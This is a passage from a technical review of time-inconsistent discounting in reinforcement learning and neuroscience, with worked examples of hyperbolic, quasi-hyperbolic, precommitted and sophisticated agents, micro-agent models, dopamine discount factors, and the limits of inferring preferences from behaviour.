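Moghimi and colleagues also report preference reversals in a simulated investment problem, but their result is not a reversal of either kind. Over 30 periods, the agent could buy one goal at the midpoint and another, twice as valuable but more expensive, at the end. The hyperbolic agent bought the early goal in 44% of simulations, compared with 28% for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. With k = 0.05, hyperbolic discounting weights the two dates at 0.57 and 0.40, a ratio of 0.7. An exponential agent with γ of about 0.977 has the same ratio, so it would rank every investment plan in the same order. The hyperbolic agent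 bought the early goal more often because it was more impatient than the exponential agent it was compared with.

### Consistent with the first step

Moghimi and colleagues call their agent time-consistent in the sense that it keeps maximising the objective it had at the start of the episode, which they describe as an assumption of precommitment. The clocked agent behaves like the precommitted agent at the 10-or-15 choice, but it doesn't need to be held to its plan. On arrival, it assigns the 15 a higher value, whereas the precommitted agent would rather take the 10.

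Whether the clock corrects a mistake depends on why the agent discounts. If its discount curve represents uncertainty about a constant risk, the agent with a clock is right to become more patient, because surviving longer is evidence that the risk is low. The agent that restarts its curve at each step ignores this evidence. If the curve represents a preference for early rewards, there is no such evidence, and the clock only makes the agent follow its first-step preferences over those it would have at later steps.

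The Atari experiments are closer to the second case. The games have no hidden hazard rate drawn for each episode, and Moghimi and colleagues switched off the sticky actions that Fedus and colleagues had used. The agent's weighting rule makes it more patient as an episode continues, whether or not it has learned anything about the risk.

The agent's choice then depends on when its clock starts. An agent whose clock starts five steps before the 10-or-15 choice waits for the 15, while one whose clock starts at the choice takes the 10. Both are time-consistent. But if an operator resets the first agent's clock just as it reaches the choice, its weights return to those of step 0, and it takes the 10 after planning to wait.

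## Learning to bind or to anticipate one's later choices

A clock removes an agent's preference reversals. Without one, the agent can still bind itself to its first plan, or predict its later choices and plan around them. Researchers have turned both approaches into learning algorithms for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which applies one extra penalty to every reward that isn't immediate. The return is

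r₀ + σ(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and σ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the present bias. At σ = 1 there is no bias and the discounting is exponential.

In the 10-or-15 choice with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the 15 is worth 15 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 7.1 at the moment of choice, so the agent takes the 10. One step earlier, σ multiplies both rewards. The 10 is then worth 4.75 and the 15 is worth 6.77, so the agent plans to wait. It has the same plan at every earlier step, because σ cancels out of the comparison. The agent's preference changes only at the last step, rather than gradually as the rewards approach, as a hyperbolic agent's does, and this makes the problem much easier to solve.

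### One special action, then an ordinary policy

The return can also be written as

r₀ + σγ × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The bracketed term is the ordinary exponential return from the next step onward. Whatever the agent does first, the best continuation therefore maximises the exponential return, and a single stationary policy does this from every state. The best plan to be bound to starts with the action that maximises the immediate reward plus σγ times the expected exponential value of the next state, then follows that stationary policy.

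Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, proved this and gave an algorithm that learns the plan from experience. It keeps two tables. The first, Z, learns exponential values by ordinary Q-learning. The second, Q, moves each entry towards

(1 − σ) × reward + σ × Z(state, action)

Multiplying Z by σ shrinks the immediate reward along with the later ones, and the first term restores it. The agent picks its first action from Q and all later actions from Z. Since Z never depends on Q, the usual guarantee for Q-learning still applies, and both tables converge to the correct values with probability 1. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and every state-action pair is updated in each round. In practice, the last condition requires a simulator.

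Eshwar tested the algorithm on a shop that can hold two items. An item costs 5 and sells for 9, and each unsold item costs 2 a day to store. Daily demand is 0, 1 or 2 items with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the discounting uses σ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. If the shop starts empty, the best plan is to order one item on the first day and refill to two on every later day. Ordering a second item on the first day would lower that day's expected profit by 1.5 and raise later discounted profit by 2.25. An agent with exponential discounting would order the second item, but with σ = 0.3 the later gain counts for only 0.68. The algorithm learned the same plan as a direct calculation gives.

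The precommitted agent needs a clock only to distinguish the first step from later ones. If it used the Q table every day, it would be a naive agent, ordering one item whenever the shop was empty and always intending to refill to two from the next day on.

### An equilibrium among successive selves

An agent that cannot bind its later choices needs a plan that it will actually follow. The standard approach, which goes back to Strotz, treats the agent at each step as a separate player, or self, in a game. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a stationary policy from which no self can gain by deviating if all later selves follow it. The policy may choose at random, but every action it might take in a state must have the highest quasi-hyperbolic value there.

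*Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a two-state problem, using σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. In state 1 the agent can go or linger. Going brings no reward and always leads to state 2. Lingering brings a reward of 2 and leads to state 2 half the time; otherwise the agent stays in state 1. In state 2 the agent collects a reward of 17 and returns to state 1.

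If all later selves go, the exponential values of the two states are 37.8 and 47.2. Going now is worth 0.4 × 47.2 = 18.89 and lingering is worth 2 + 0.4 × 42.5 = 19.00, so the present self lingers. If all later selves linger, the exponential values fall to 31.4 and 42.1. Going is then worth 16.86 and lingering 16.71, so the present self goes. (The published table has 16.83 and 16.77, which leads to the same choice.) Neither policy is therefore an equilibrium. But if later selves linger half the time, both actions are worth exactly 18, so lingering half the time is an equilibrium.

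### Why the usual methods can cycle

Value iteration, the standard way to solve a known problem, repeatedly replaces every estimate with its Bellman target. It works because each round shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so all starting points lead to the same answer.

A quasi-hyperbolic value needs a different target. The value of the next step counts the next reward, r′, at full weight, but from the present step that reward should carry the penalty σ. The corrected target is

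r − (1 − σ)γr′ + γW(next state, next action)

where W is the quasi-hyperbolic value. Suppose going and lingering have almost equal estimates in state 1. In ordinary value iteration it hardly matters which of two nearly tied actions the target assumes. Here, switching from going to lingering raises r′ from 0 to 2 and lowers the target for state 2 by 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8. Because of this jump, a round of updates can push estimates apart. In the two-state problem there is nothing for the estimates to settle on if the target always assumes the single highest-valued action. Assuming that the agent goes makes lingering look better, and assuming that it lingers makes going look better.

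Policy iteration computes the values of the current policy, switches to the best actions under those values, and repeats. With exponential discounting, each round makes the policy at least as good in every state, so the algorithm cannot cycle between policies. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) points out that this improvement generally fails under time inconsistency, because the goal is an equilibrium rather than a higher value.

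*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) gives an example that resembles procrastination. At each step the agent receives a penalty of 2 for staying where it is or 6 for leaving for good. Its discount curve is almost quasi-hyperbolic, with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. If the next self will leave, the penalty for staying now is 2 plus about 3 in discounted later penalties, which is less than 6, so the agent stays. If later selves will nearly always stay, the discounted later penalties come to about 51, so the agent leaves. Policy iteration therefore alternates between these two policies forever.

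Cao and Wang include a small bonus for random behaviour, and their example has exactly one equilibrium, in which the agent leaves slightly less than half the time. Policy iteration moves away from this equilibrium even if it starts very close to it. They also prove that policy iteration converges quickly to a unique equilibrium if discounting is strong enough. A larger bonus makes this condition easier to meet but makes the result a worse approximation to an equilibrium of the problem without the bonus.

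### A learning rule that can settle on a mixture

The algorithm of Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues learns an equilibrium from experience. It keeps a table of quasi-hyperbolic values, W, and a score for each action in each state. The policy picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(score). Each round makes two changes:

- It moves each value towards the corrected target, drawing the next action from the current policy.
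- It raises an action's score if the action's value is above the policy's average in that state, and lowers the score if it is below.

The scores change on a faster timescale than the values, so the policy can adapt before the values move far. In the two-state problem, the policy chooses going while going has the higher estimated value, and the estimates move towards 18.89 for going and 19.00 for lingering. When lingering eventually overtakes going, the policy switches, and the estimates move towards 16.86 for going and 16.71 for lingering, which would put going ahead again. The two movements push the estimates onto the line where both actions have equal value, and along it to 18 for both.

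Eshwar and colleagues proved that if the values and the policy converge, the resulting policy is an equilibrium, but they did not prove that the algorithm always converges.

They tested it on a showroom with room for two items. Each item costs 500, sells for 900 and costs 50 a day to store, and σ and γ are again 0.3 and 0.9. Demand is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Different runs found three equilibria. There can be several because the best order today depends on the orders that later selves will place, and more than one pattern of orders can be optimal if later selves also follow it.

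| Policy | Order when empty | Order with one in stock | Value from empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refill to two | 2 | 1 | 1,228 |
| First equilibrium | 1 (30%) or 2 (70%) | 0 | 1,064 |
| Second equilibrium | 1 (53%) or 2 (47%) | 0 (53%) or 1 (47%) | 1,053 |
| Third equilibrium | 1 (80%) or 2 (20%) | 1 | 1,041 |
| Naive manager | 1 | 0 | 831 |

The policy in the first row came from a variant that followed the gradient of the quasi-hyperbolic value. It is worth more than any of the three equilibria, but a manager has a reason to depart from it, because ordering one item today and refilling to two from tomorrow is worth more still (1,235.5). A naive manager, who reasons this way every day, ends up with 831, about 33% less than under the best plan a manager could be bound to. The best equilibrium is worth about 14% less than that plan.

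These experiments are tiny, and the tables they use would not scale to a large problem. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria in continuous-time problems as very limited.

### Three agents on one problem

The table below shows how each kind of agent behaves in the two-state problem. The values are quasi-hyperbolic and measured from a start in state 1. The last column gives the undiscounted average over a long run.

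| Agent | Behaviour in state 1 | Value | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Always lingers | 16.71 | 7.00 |
| Sophisticated | Lingers half the time | 18.00 | 7.86 |
| Precommitted | Lingers on the first step only | 19.00 | 8.50 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Always goes | 18.89 | 8.50 |

Eshwar's two tables, Q and Z, can produce three of these agents. The precommitted agent takes its first action from Q and the rest from Z. The naive agent takes every action from Q, and it expects 19.00 each time it lingers because it plans to go from then on. The exponential agent takes every action from Z. The sophisticated agent comes from the algorithm with values and scores, if that algorithm converges.

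The sophisticated agent correctly predicts its own behaviour, yet it does worse than the exponential agent even when both are judged by quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Each self would like the later selves to go but cannot make them. At the start, the agent would give up as much as 1.00 in value to be bound to the precommitted plan.

### Discounting that changes with age

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting uses the same discount curve at every step, measured from the present. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) first set out a more general theory in which the curve can depend on the agent's age. At each age k, the agent has a separate list of weights for rewards at every later date.

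Lattimore and Hutter proved that such an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when its lists are all proportional, meaning that for dates from k onward, the weights at age k equal the original weights times some positive constant. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change how plans rank. If the lists are not proportional, the relative weight of some pair of dates differs between two ages, and rewards at those dates can produce a reversal like the one in the 10-or-15 choice.

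The hyperbolic agent with a clock meets this condition, because its weights at time t are the original ones divided by S(t). So does an agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed final date and ignores any after it. Power discounting, which gives a reward at date t a weight of 1/t^β with β above 1, also meets it. With β = 2, a reward ten steps away has 25% of the weight of an immediate one at date 10, and 83% at date 100. The agent looks further ahead as time passes but never reverses a preference. A quasi-hyperbolic agent fails the condition whenever σ is below 1, because the weight of a date relative to the one before it is γ while both are in the future, but σγ once the earlier one arrives.

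For agents that fail the condition, Lattimore and Hutter proved that an equilibrium among the selves exists if there are finitely many actions and observations and the far future contributes almost nothing. The equilibrium policy may depend on the whole history, whereas a Markov perfect equilibrium depends only on the current state. In their proof, they cut the problem off at a final step, solve it backwards from there, and then move the final step further and further away. Some sequence of the resulting policies converges to an equilibrium, but the proof does not show how to find it.

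Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, found a procedure for agents that discount exponentially at every age, with a γ that changes with age and approaches a limit. If the best policy at that limit is essentially unique, all selves after some age can use it, and the procedure works backwards from there to find the earlier selves' choices. Gan and colleagues also proved that even deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem. By contrast, computing an optimal policy with a constant γ takes polynomial time.

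### How much inconsistency can cost

Lattimore and Hutter also give an example in which inconsistency leaves the agent with no reward. The agent can stop at any step, for a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. It gets nothing while it continues and nothing after it stops. Suppose it gives full weight to the current reward and the next one, and none to anything later. At the first step it prefers 2/3 on the next step to 1/2 now, so it continues. At the second it prefers 3/4 to 2/3, so it continues again. The same holds at every later step, so it never stops and its total reward is zero. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step and collects 3/4.

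An agent bound to its first plan would earn a reward of 2/3. A sophisticated agent has two equilibria, because each self prefers to wait if the next self will stop, and to stop otherwise. The selves can therefore stop at odd steps, for a reward of 1/2, or at even steps, for a reward of 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could pick the better equilibrium, but they regard the lack of a general rule for choosing as a reason to use consistent discounting instead.

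Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, so they also ignore everything beyond a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious failures seem rare in practice, presumably because most games don't keep offering a slightly better reward one step later.

Small inconsistencies can't cause large losses unless they add up. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a naive agent loses at most the total change in its weights, judged by its weights at the first step. This total is the sum, over all steps, of the absolute differences between the weights the agent gives all remaining dates at that step and at the next. Rounding errors in the weights therefore cause little loss if their total is small. An agent that discounts with γ = 0.99 but ignores everything more than 1,000 steps ahead loses less than 0.005. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is about 23 out of a possible 63, which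 is too high to rule out a large loss.

For a naive quasi-hyperbolic agent, the same calculation limits the loss to (1 − σ)γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and σ = 0.99, the limit is 0.19. If σ is instead 0.5, as in the 10-or-15 choice, the limit is 9.5, which is close to the maximum value of any plan, 10.5.

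## Agents made of many learners with different horizons

Each head of the Atari agent discounted exponentially and would have chosen consistently over time if it had acted alone. The reversals came from adding the heads' outputs together. Ten years earlier, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) built a simulated animal on the same principle in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. They wanted to reconcile two findings: animals seem to discount hyperbolically, but the learning rule that best matches the activity of their dopamine neurons discounts exponentially.

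### A vote among micro-agents

The simulated animal consists of many small learners, called micro-agents. Each has its own discount factor, drawn at random between 0 and 1, its own belief about the current state, and its own table of state values. When a micro-agent moves from one state to the next, it computes

error = γᵈ × (reward + value of the new state) − value of the old state

where d is the number of steps spent in the old state. It then moves the old state's value by a fraction of this error. Only the animal as a whole can act. It adds up the micro-agents' values for each available action, with equal weights, and picks actions with probabilities in proportion to the totals.

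Kurth-Nelson and Redish measured the animal's discounting with a standard task from animal psychology. One lever gave a reward after a fixed delay. The other gave a reward of a different size, and they adjusted its delay until the animal chose both levers equally often over 300 trials. They repeated this for several fixed delays.

The relation between the two delays shows which discount curve the agent uses. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 15. With exponential discounting and γ = 0.9, they are equally attractive when the 15 comes 3.8 steps after the 10, however far away both are. With weights 1/(1 + t), they are equally attractive when the delay of the 15 is 1.5 times the delay of the 10, plus 0.5. Plotting the delay of the larger reward against that of the smaller therefore gives a line whose slope is 1 for an exponential discounter and the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller for a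 hyperbolic one.

The simulated animal's slopes matched the ratio of the rewards. With 200 micro-agents, a hyperbola fit its discount curve with a score of 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Adding more patient micro-agents made the curve shallower, and adding more impatient ones made it steeper. The simulation shows that micro-agents that each discount exponentially can together produce hyperbolic choices, but animals may produce them another way, since any mechanism with the same discount curve would give the same results.

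The micro-agents also need separate value tables. Suppose a reward is ten steps away. If the ten steps form a single long state, averaging γ¹⁰ over all discount factors gives the hyperbolic weight of 1/11, or 0.09. If they are ten separate states, micro-agents with their own tables still give 0.09, because each multiplies by its own γ ten times before the animal averages the results. Micro-agents that share one table average at every step instead. The average γ is 1/2, so the weight falls to (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.001. The animal is then a very impatient but consistent exponential discounter over the chain.

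### When the agent binds itself

*Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) reviews simulations of precommitment in which the agent first chooses between an open and a bound route, as in the earlier 10-or-15 example. Of the four reinforcement learning models of hyperbolic discounting compared, only the micro-agents learned to take the bound route. The other three discounted hyperbolically only across a single transition or in problems without choices. Their discounting restarted at each transition, so a reward that ranked first at the choice also ranked first from further away.

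The micro-agents can precommit because they learn from what the whole animal does. This makes the animal sophisticated, like an Atari agent whose heads all use the agent's actual next action. Kurth-Nelson and Redish point out that precommitment could arise this way from reinforcement alone, without the animal consciously anticipating its own lapse.

The preference for binding can be mild. In the choice between 10 and 15 with weights 1/(1 + t), an animal that chooses in proportion to its values takes the smaller reward 57% of the time. Five steps earlier, the open route is therefore worth 0.57 × 1.67 + 0.43 × 2.14 = 1.87. The bound route is worth 2.14, so the animal picks it only 53% of the time.

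Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that three conditions affect this preference. The first is the contrast between the rewards. Precommitment is more attractive when the later reward is much larger and much more delayed. If the later reward in the example changes from 15 after one step to 60 after ten steps, the animal picks the bound route 61% of the time.

The second is how long before the choice the agent can bind itself, which matters most for impulsive agents. Suppose the weights are 1/(1 + kt):

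| Steepness of discounting | Takes the 10 at the choice | Picks the bound route one step before | Picks the bound route five steps before |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 88% | 45% | 55% |
| k = 0.6 | 52% | 51% | 53% |

The impulsive agent avoids the bound route when the 10 is one step away, but from five steps away it favours that route more strongly than the patient agent does. It has more to gain from binding because it would almost always end up with the 10 otherwise, while the patient agent would still get the 15 nearly half the time. In the published simulations, too, the most impulsive agents had the strongest preference for precommitment.

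The third condition is the exact shape of the discount curve at long delays. Kurth-Nelson and Redish used the measured discount curves of two people to predict how each would treat a choice between $100 at once and $150 a day later if they could commit themselves six days in advance. The best-fitting hyperbolas for the two people were nearly identical, but the model predicted that one would avoid precommitment and the other, who more strongly preferred the immediate $100, would favour it. Six days ahead, the ranking depends on whether the weight falls by more than a third between the sixth and seventh day, and a fitted hyperbola can easily miss such a difference. The paper does not report whether either person was actually willing to precommit.

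### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

The firing of dopamine neurons resembles the error signal in the learning rule. When a cue signals a reward, their response grows with the reward's discounted value. Researchers can therefore estimate a neuron's discount factor from its responses to cues that signal rewards after different delays.

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice to associate four odours with water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They analysed 50 dopamine neurons. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward 3.75 seconds away is worth 38% of its immediate value at a discount factor one standard deviation above the average,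 and 2% at one standard deviation below.

Exponential curves fit the responses of single neurons better than hyperbolic curves did. Kobayashi and Schultz had earlier reported hyperbolic discounting in single neurons, but Masset and colleagues attribute that result to the unannounced rewards used in the zero-delay condition, because surprise makes the response unusually large.

In a second task, 13 mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. The activity of some neurons rose along the way, while in others it fell or changed direction. Different discount factors can explain this. If the value of the mouse's position grows by 25% per step, a neuron with γ = 0.8 signals no error, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A neuron with a higher γ signals a positive error that grows with the value, and one with a lower γ signals an increasingly negative error. Masset and colleagues recorded 43 neurons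 in both tasks, and the discount factors estimated from the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.45. This suggests that a neuron's discount factor, or at least its rank among the other neurons, is a property of the cell rather than the task.

Sousa (2024), in *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar variety in 43 neurons from six mice, with delays of up to six seconds. The supplement to the journal version, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), shows that 29 of the neurons came from two of the mice. Late in each session, the experimenters dropped either the shortest or the longest delay. Dropping the longest lowered the neurons' discount factors, but dropping the shortest had no significant effect. A neuron could thus keep its rank by discount factor while discount factors rise or fall across the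 whole population. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats also have different horizons in different parts of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine.

These findings provide the parts that Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model needs, but they don't establish how the brain combines those parts. The mice in both odour experiments never chose between a sooner and a later reward. Masset and colleagues estimated each mouse's discounting from how eagerly it licked before the water came, and found no correlation between this estimate and the discount factors of its neurons.

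It is also unclear whether each neuron trains a separate value function. A model with separate value functions and a model with one shared value function both fitted the corridor data. In the micro-agent simulations, only separate value functions produced hyperbolic discounting over a chain of states.

An animal with separate values for different horizons could still choose consistently. The values at two discount factors are enough to recover the size and delay of a single reward. If the values are 7.29 at γ = 0.9 and 2.16 at γ = 0.6, their ratio is 2.16/7.29 = (0.6/0.9)³, so the reward is three steps away and its size is 7.29/0.9³ = 10. Masset and colleagues showed that a small network can learn to extract the delay in this way, and Sousa decoded reward times from the neurons' responses. An animal that can recover sizes and delays could apply any discount curve to them, including an exponential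 one. Masset and colleagues leave open how the brain recruits neurons with different horizons to suit a task.

### Selecting one horizon at a time

An engineered agent can avoid mixing horizons by using only one in each episode. Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, learns a family of policies for each Atari game, with different discount factors and amounts of exploration. At the start of each episode, a separate learner picks one policy, favouring those that have recently scored well, and the agent follows it until the episode ends.

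Agent57 keeps the same γ throughout an episode, so discounting gives it no reason to abandon a plan within that episode. It may choose differently in the next one. Switching γ mid-episode could make it abandon a plan, as in the earlier choice between 10 now and 12 after five steps.

### A gate that changes the mixture

Samiei and colleagues let the mixture of horizons change from state to state. They motivate this with a fork where the right branch is better only at intermediate values of γ. The left branch gives 10 at once. The right branch gives nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A lower γ discounts the 50 too heavily, and at a higher γ the −50 cancels too much of it. At γ = 0.5 the right branch is worth 12.5, and at γ = 1 it is worth nothing.

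The best γ also varied in the grid tasks. When an agent had to collect 40 small rewards from two clusters, the best γ rose from 0.938 to 0.969 as the rewards became more spread out. In a task with one large goal, any γ from about 0.97 to 0.998 worked well.

A small network called a gate weights the agent's ten value tables and learns to make their weighted sum predict the undiscounted return. If every table were exact, the gate could put all its weight on the table with γ = 1, which would predict that return perfectly. In the collecting task, the gate instead mostly used tables with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.97. The weights must therefore partly reflect how well the agent has learned each table, as well as which horizon suits the task.

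The weights differed considerably between the ten training runs, each of which went through the three tasks in turn with a different random seed.

| Task | Discount factors that worked best alone | What the gate favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 40 rewards | 0.938 and 0.969 | Mostly values from 0.5 to 0.969 |
| Reaching a goal worth 40 | About 0.97 to 0.998 | Effective values, except in two runs |
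| Reaching 36 before it disappears, then collecting 4 | 0.992, with 0.984 close behind | 0.992 in two runs, 0.984 in one, 0.969 in one, worse values in five |

The paper accounts for nine of the ten runs in the third task. Some runs reached the 36-point reward although an agent with only the favoured discount factor would have failed, so the mixture did more than pick a single γ. The runs differed in how many of the last 4 points they collected, perhaps because too little time remained after the large reward. At each change of task, the experimenters also helped the agent adapt by resetting its exploration and giving it a learning rate chosen for the new task.

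The fork also shows how shifting weights could reverse a plan, though the paper does not test this. Suppose the agent is one step before the fork, and the gate puts all its weight on γ = 1. The left branch is worth 10 and the right branch 0, so the agent plans to go left. At the fork, the gate puts all its weight on γ = 0.5. The right branch is now worth 12.5, so the agent goes right and gets a total reward of 0. The agent has learned nothing new about either branch, and the ranking in each table has not changed.

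Because the tables learn from the agent's actual behaviour, the γ = 1 table gives the open fork a value of 0. One step earlier, the agent would give up as much as 10 to commit to the left branch. A gate whose weights followed the clocked agent's rule would make the agent follow its plans. But training the gate to predict returns does not impose that rule, since the agent could accurately predict a return of 0 and still go right.

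### Planning and habit with the same discount factor

Two systems can value the same action differently even when they discount identically. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a dieter who encounters a biscuit tin. A planning system uses a model of the world to work out the consequences of each action. A habit system stores a value for each action, learned gradually from past rewards, with no record of what the action leads to. The dieter acts on a weighted average of the two systems' values.

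Suppose both systems use γ = 0.9. Eating a biscuit gives an immediate reward of 10, and abstaining brings a health benefit of 20 after five steps, which has a discounted value of 20 × 0.9⁵ = 11.8. Before the person reaches the tin, only the planning system has any influence, so they intend to abstain. Seeing the tin activates the habit system, which has learned that eating is worth 10. The person has never abstained long enough to get the benefit, so the habit system's stored value for abstaining is 0. With equal weights, eating is worth 10 and abstaining 5.9, so the person eats the biscuit. The same happens whenever the habit system has more than about 15% of the weight.

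Story and colleagues set up their version so that the planning system is exactly indifferent, so any weight on the habit system produces a preference for eating. They describe the tin as making information from past experience available. But that information gives the person no better reason to eat, because the planning system had already counted the biscuit's full value. The preference changes because the habit system, which leaves out the health benefit, now influences the choice. This resembles the Atari agent that planned by lookahead and acted directly on its Q-values, except that here the planning system keeps some influence over the action.

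This account predicts that reversals depend on cues and become stronger as a habit forms, whereas hyperbolic discounting predicts them whenever a reward gets close. The evidence that Story and colleagues review gives some support to the role of cues, since people who have stopped taking drugs often relapse when they return to places where they used to take them. The evidence for the hyperbolic prediction is mixed. In one experiment with real money over several weeks, people's choices at any one time fitted a hyperbola, but switches towards the sooner amount were not significantly more common than switches away from it. An earlier experiment did find the hyperbolic pattern.

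Some reversals can occur without hyperbolic discounting or habit. In another study, women preferred to avoid spinal anaesthesia about a month before giving birth, but many chose it during labour because pain had made relief more valuable than they had expected.

The person at the biscuit tin is naive, because the planning system doesn't account for the habit system's influence. A planner that accounted for it could keep the tin out of sight, just as the micro-agents learn to take the bound route. The reversal itself would disappear, without binding or any change to γ, if the habit system experienced the health benefit often enough to attribute it to abstaining. Both systems would then value abstaining at 11.8.

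## What behaviour can show about an agent's consistency

In the biscuit tin example, we could tell that the person had abandoned a plan because we knew what each system valued before and after they saw the tin. An observer usually sees only actions. In the 10-or-15 choice, an agent with weights 1/(1 + t) and an exponential agent with γ = 0.6 both take the 10 when they reach the choice. Only the first agent preferred to wait for the 15 when the choice was still some way off, and its actions don't show this.

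### A reward for every policy

An observer who doesn't know the rewards can't rule out a consistent exponential agent by watching a deterministic stationary policy, even if a naive hyperbolic agent produced it. Any such policy is optimal for an exponential agent that receives a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other action. With γ = 0.9, following the policy is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from every state, and deviating once before returning to it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

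Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, used this reward in a more general argument. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases. The same behaviour fits a planner that maximises the reward above at each step, a planner that minimises its negative, and a planner that ignores rewards altogether. More observation can't distinguish these planners, because the argument already assumes the observer knows the whole policy.

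Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because these three are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be, while a realistic account of someone's biases is probably more complex. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since complexity depends on the description language.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the methods of econometrics with those of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Both fields usually assume that people maximise expected reward with a single discount factor. A method that starts from this assumption can't test whether someone is consistent.

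An observer can learn more from behaviour by making an assumption about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's reward function stays the same while the number of steps they look ahead varies with the situation. In a road-crossing game, the model's top prediction matched 64.7% of people's actions in new episodes, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In a driving game, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Someone whose foresight varies could reverse a plan in the same way as an agent that searches to a limited depth. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that some other reward would explain the same actions without any variation in foresight.

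### What the actions of hyperbolic agents reveal

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, asked what an observer who knows an agent's discount function and how the environment works could infer from unlimited data. In their main example, an agent that weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. If it buys the membership, it can then either go home or exercise, which gives a reward of −16 and then a reward of 30 one step later.

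At the start, buying a gym membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The resolute policy, Skalse and Abate's version of precommitment, buys the membership and exercises. The naive policy buys the membership and then goes home, and the sophisticated policy goes home at once.

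Skalse and Abate proved that all three coincide with the ordinary optimal policy under exponential discounting. An exponential agent with accurate values would therefore never pay 1 for a membership and then go home without using it, so an observer who knows the rewards can rule out such an agent after seeing this behaviour. An observer who doesn't know the rewards could suppose that the agent likes owning memberships.

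Taking different actions in the same state is a less reliable sign of inconsistency, since an agent that tracks time can do this while keeping to its plans. In an example from the paper's longer 2024 version, the resolute agent's action depends on when it reaches the choice, while the naive and sophisticated agents' actions do not.

Skalse and Abate modelled noisy behaviour by having each agent choose an action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. An observer can infer from these probabilities how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state is overall. They proved that, for the naive and sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, the resulting action values differ by the same amount for every action.

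An agent with weights 1/(1 + t) values an immediate reward of 10 at 10 and a reward of 15 one step later at 7.5, a difference of 2.5. If the rewards were 20 and 35, it would value them at 20 and 17.5, again a difference of 2.5, and would behave identically. But an exponential agent with γ = 0.6 would take the 10 in the first case, because it values the delayed 15 at 9, and would wait in the second, because it values the delayed 35 at 21.

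Skalse and Abate proved that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, whenever two discount functions give a different relative weight to the next step. Every reward function then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under the other. An observer therefore can't generally work out what a person who discounts hyperbolically would choose with consistent preferences from their actions alone. But the theorem guarantees only that a misleading counterpart exists, so an observer with independent reasons to rule out some rewards could do better.

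### Comparing a plan with the later act

The most direct test compares what the agent prefers in advance with what it does. Suppose the observer adds two side routes five steps before the 10-or-15 choice, with no penalty for taking either. One leads only to the 10 and the other only to the 15, with the usual delays. The hyperbolic agent picks the route to the 15, which it values at 2.14 against 1.67 for the 10. The exponential agent with γ = 0.6 picks the route to the 10, which it values at 0.78 against 0.70 for the 15. Both agents take the 10 if they arrive at the original choice with both options open, so their behaviour differs only at the side routes.

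The observer should ask what the agent would prefer to happen, not what it expects to do. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will take the 10, so its forecast matches its action even though it would rather have waited.

Everything else has to stay the same between the two measurements. If the agent is still training, policy churn or anything it has learned about the rewards can change its choice.

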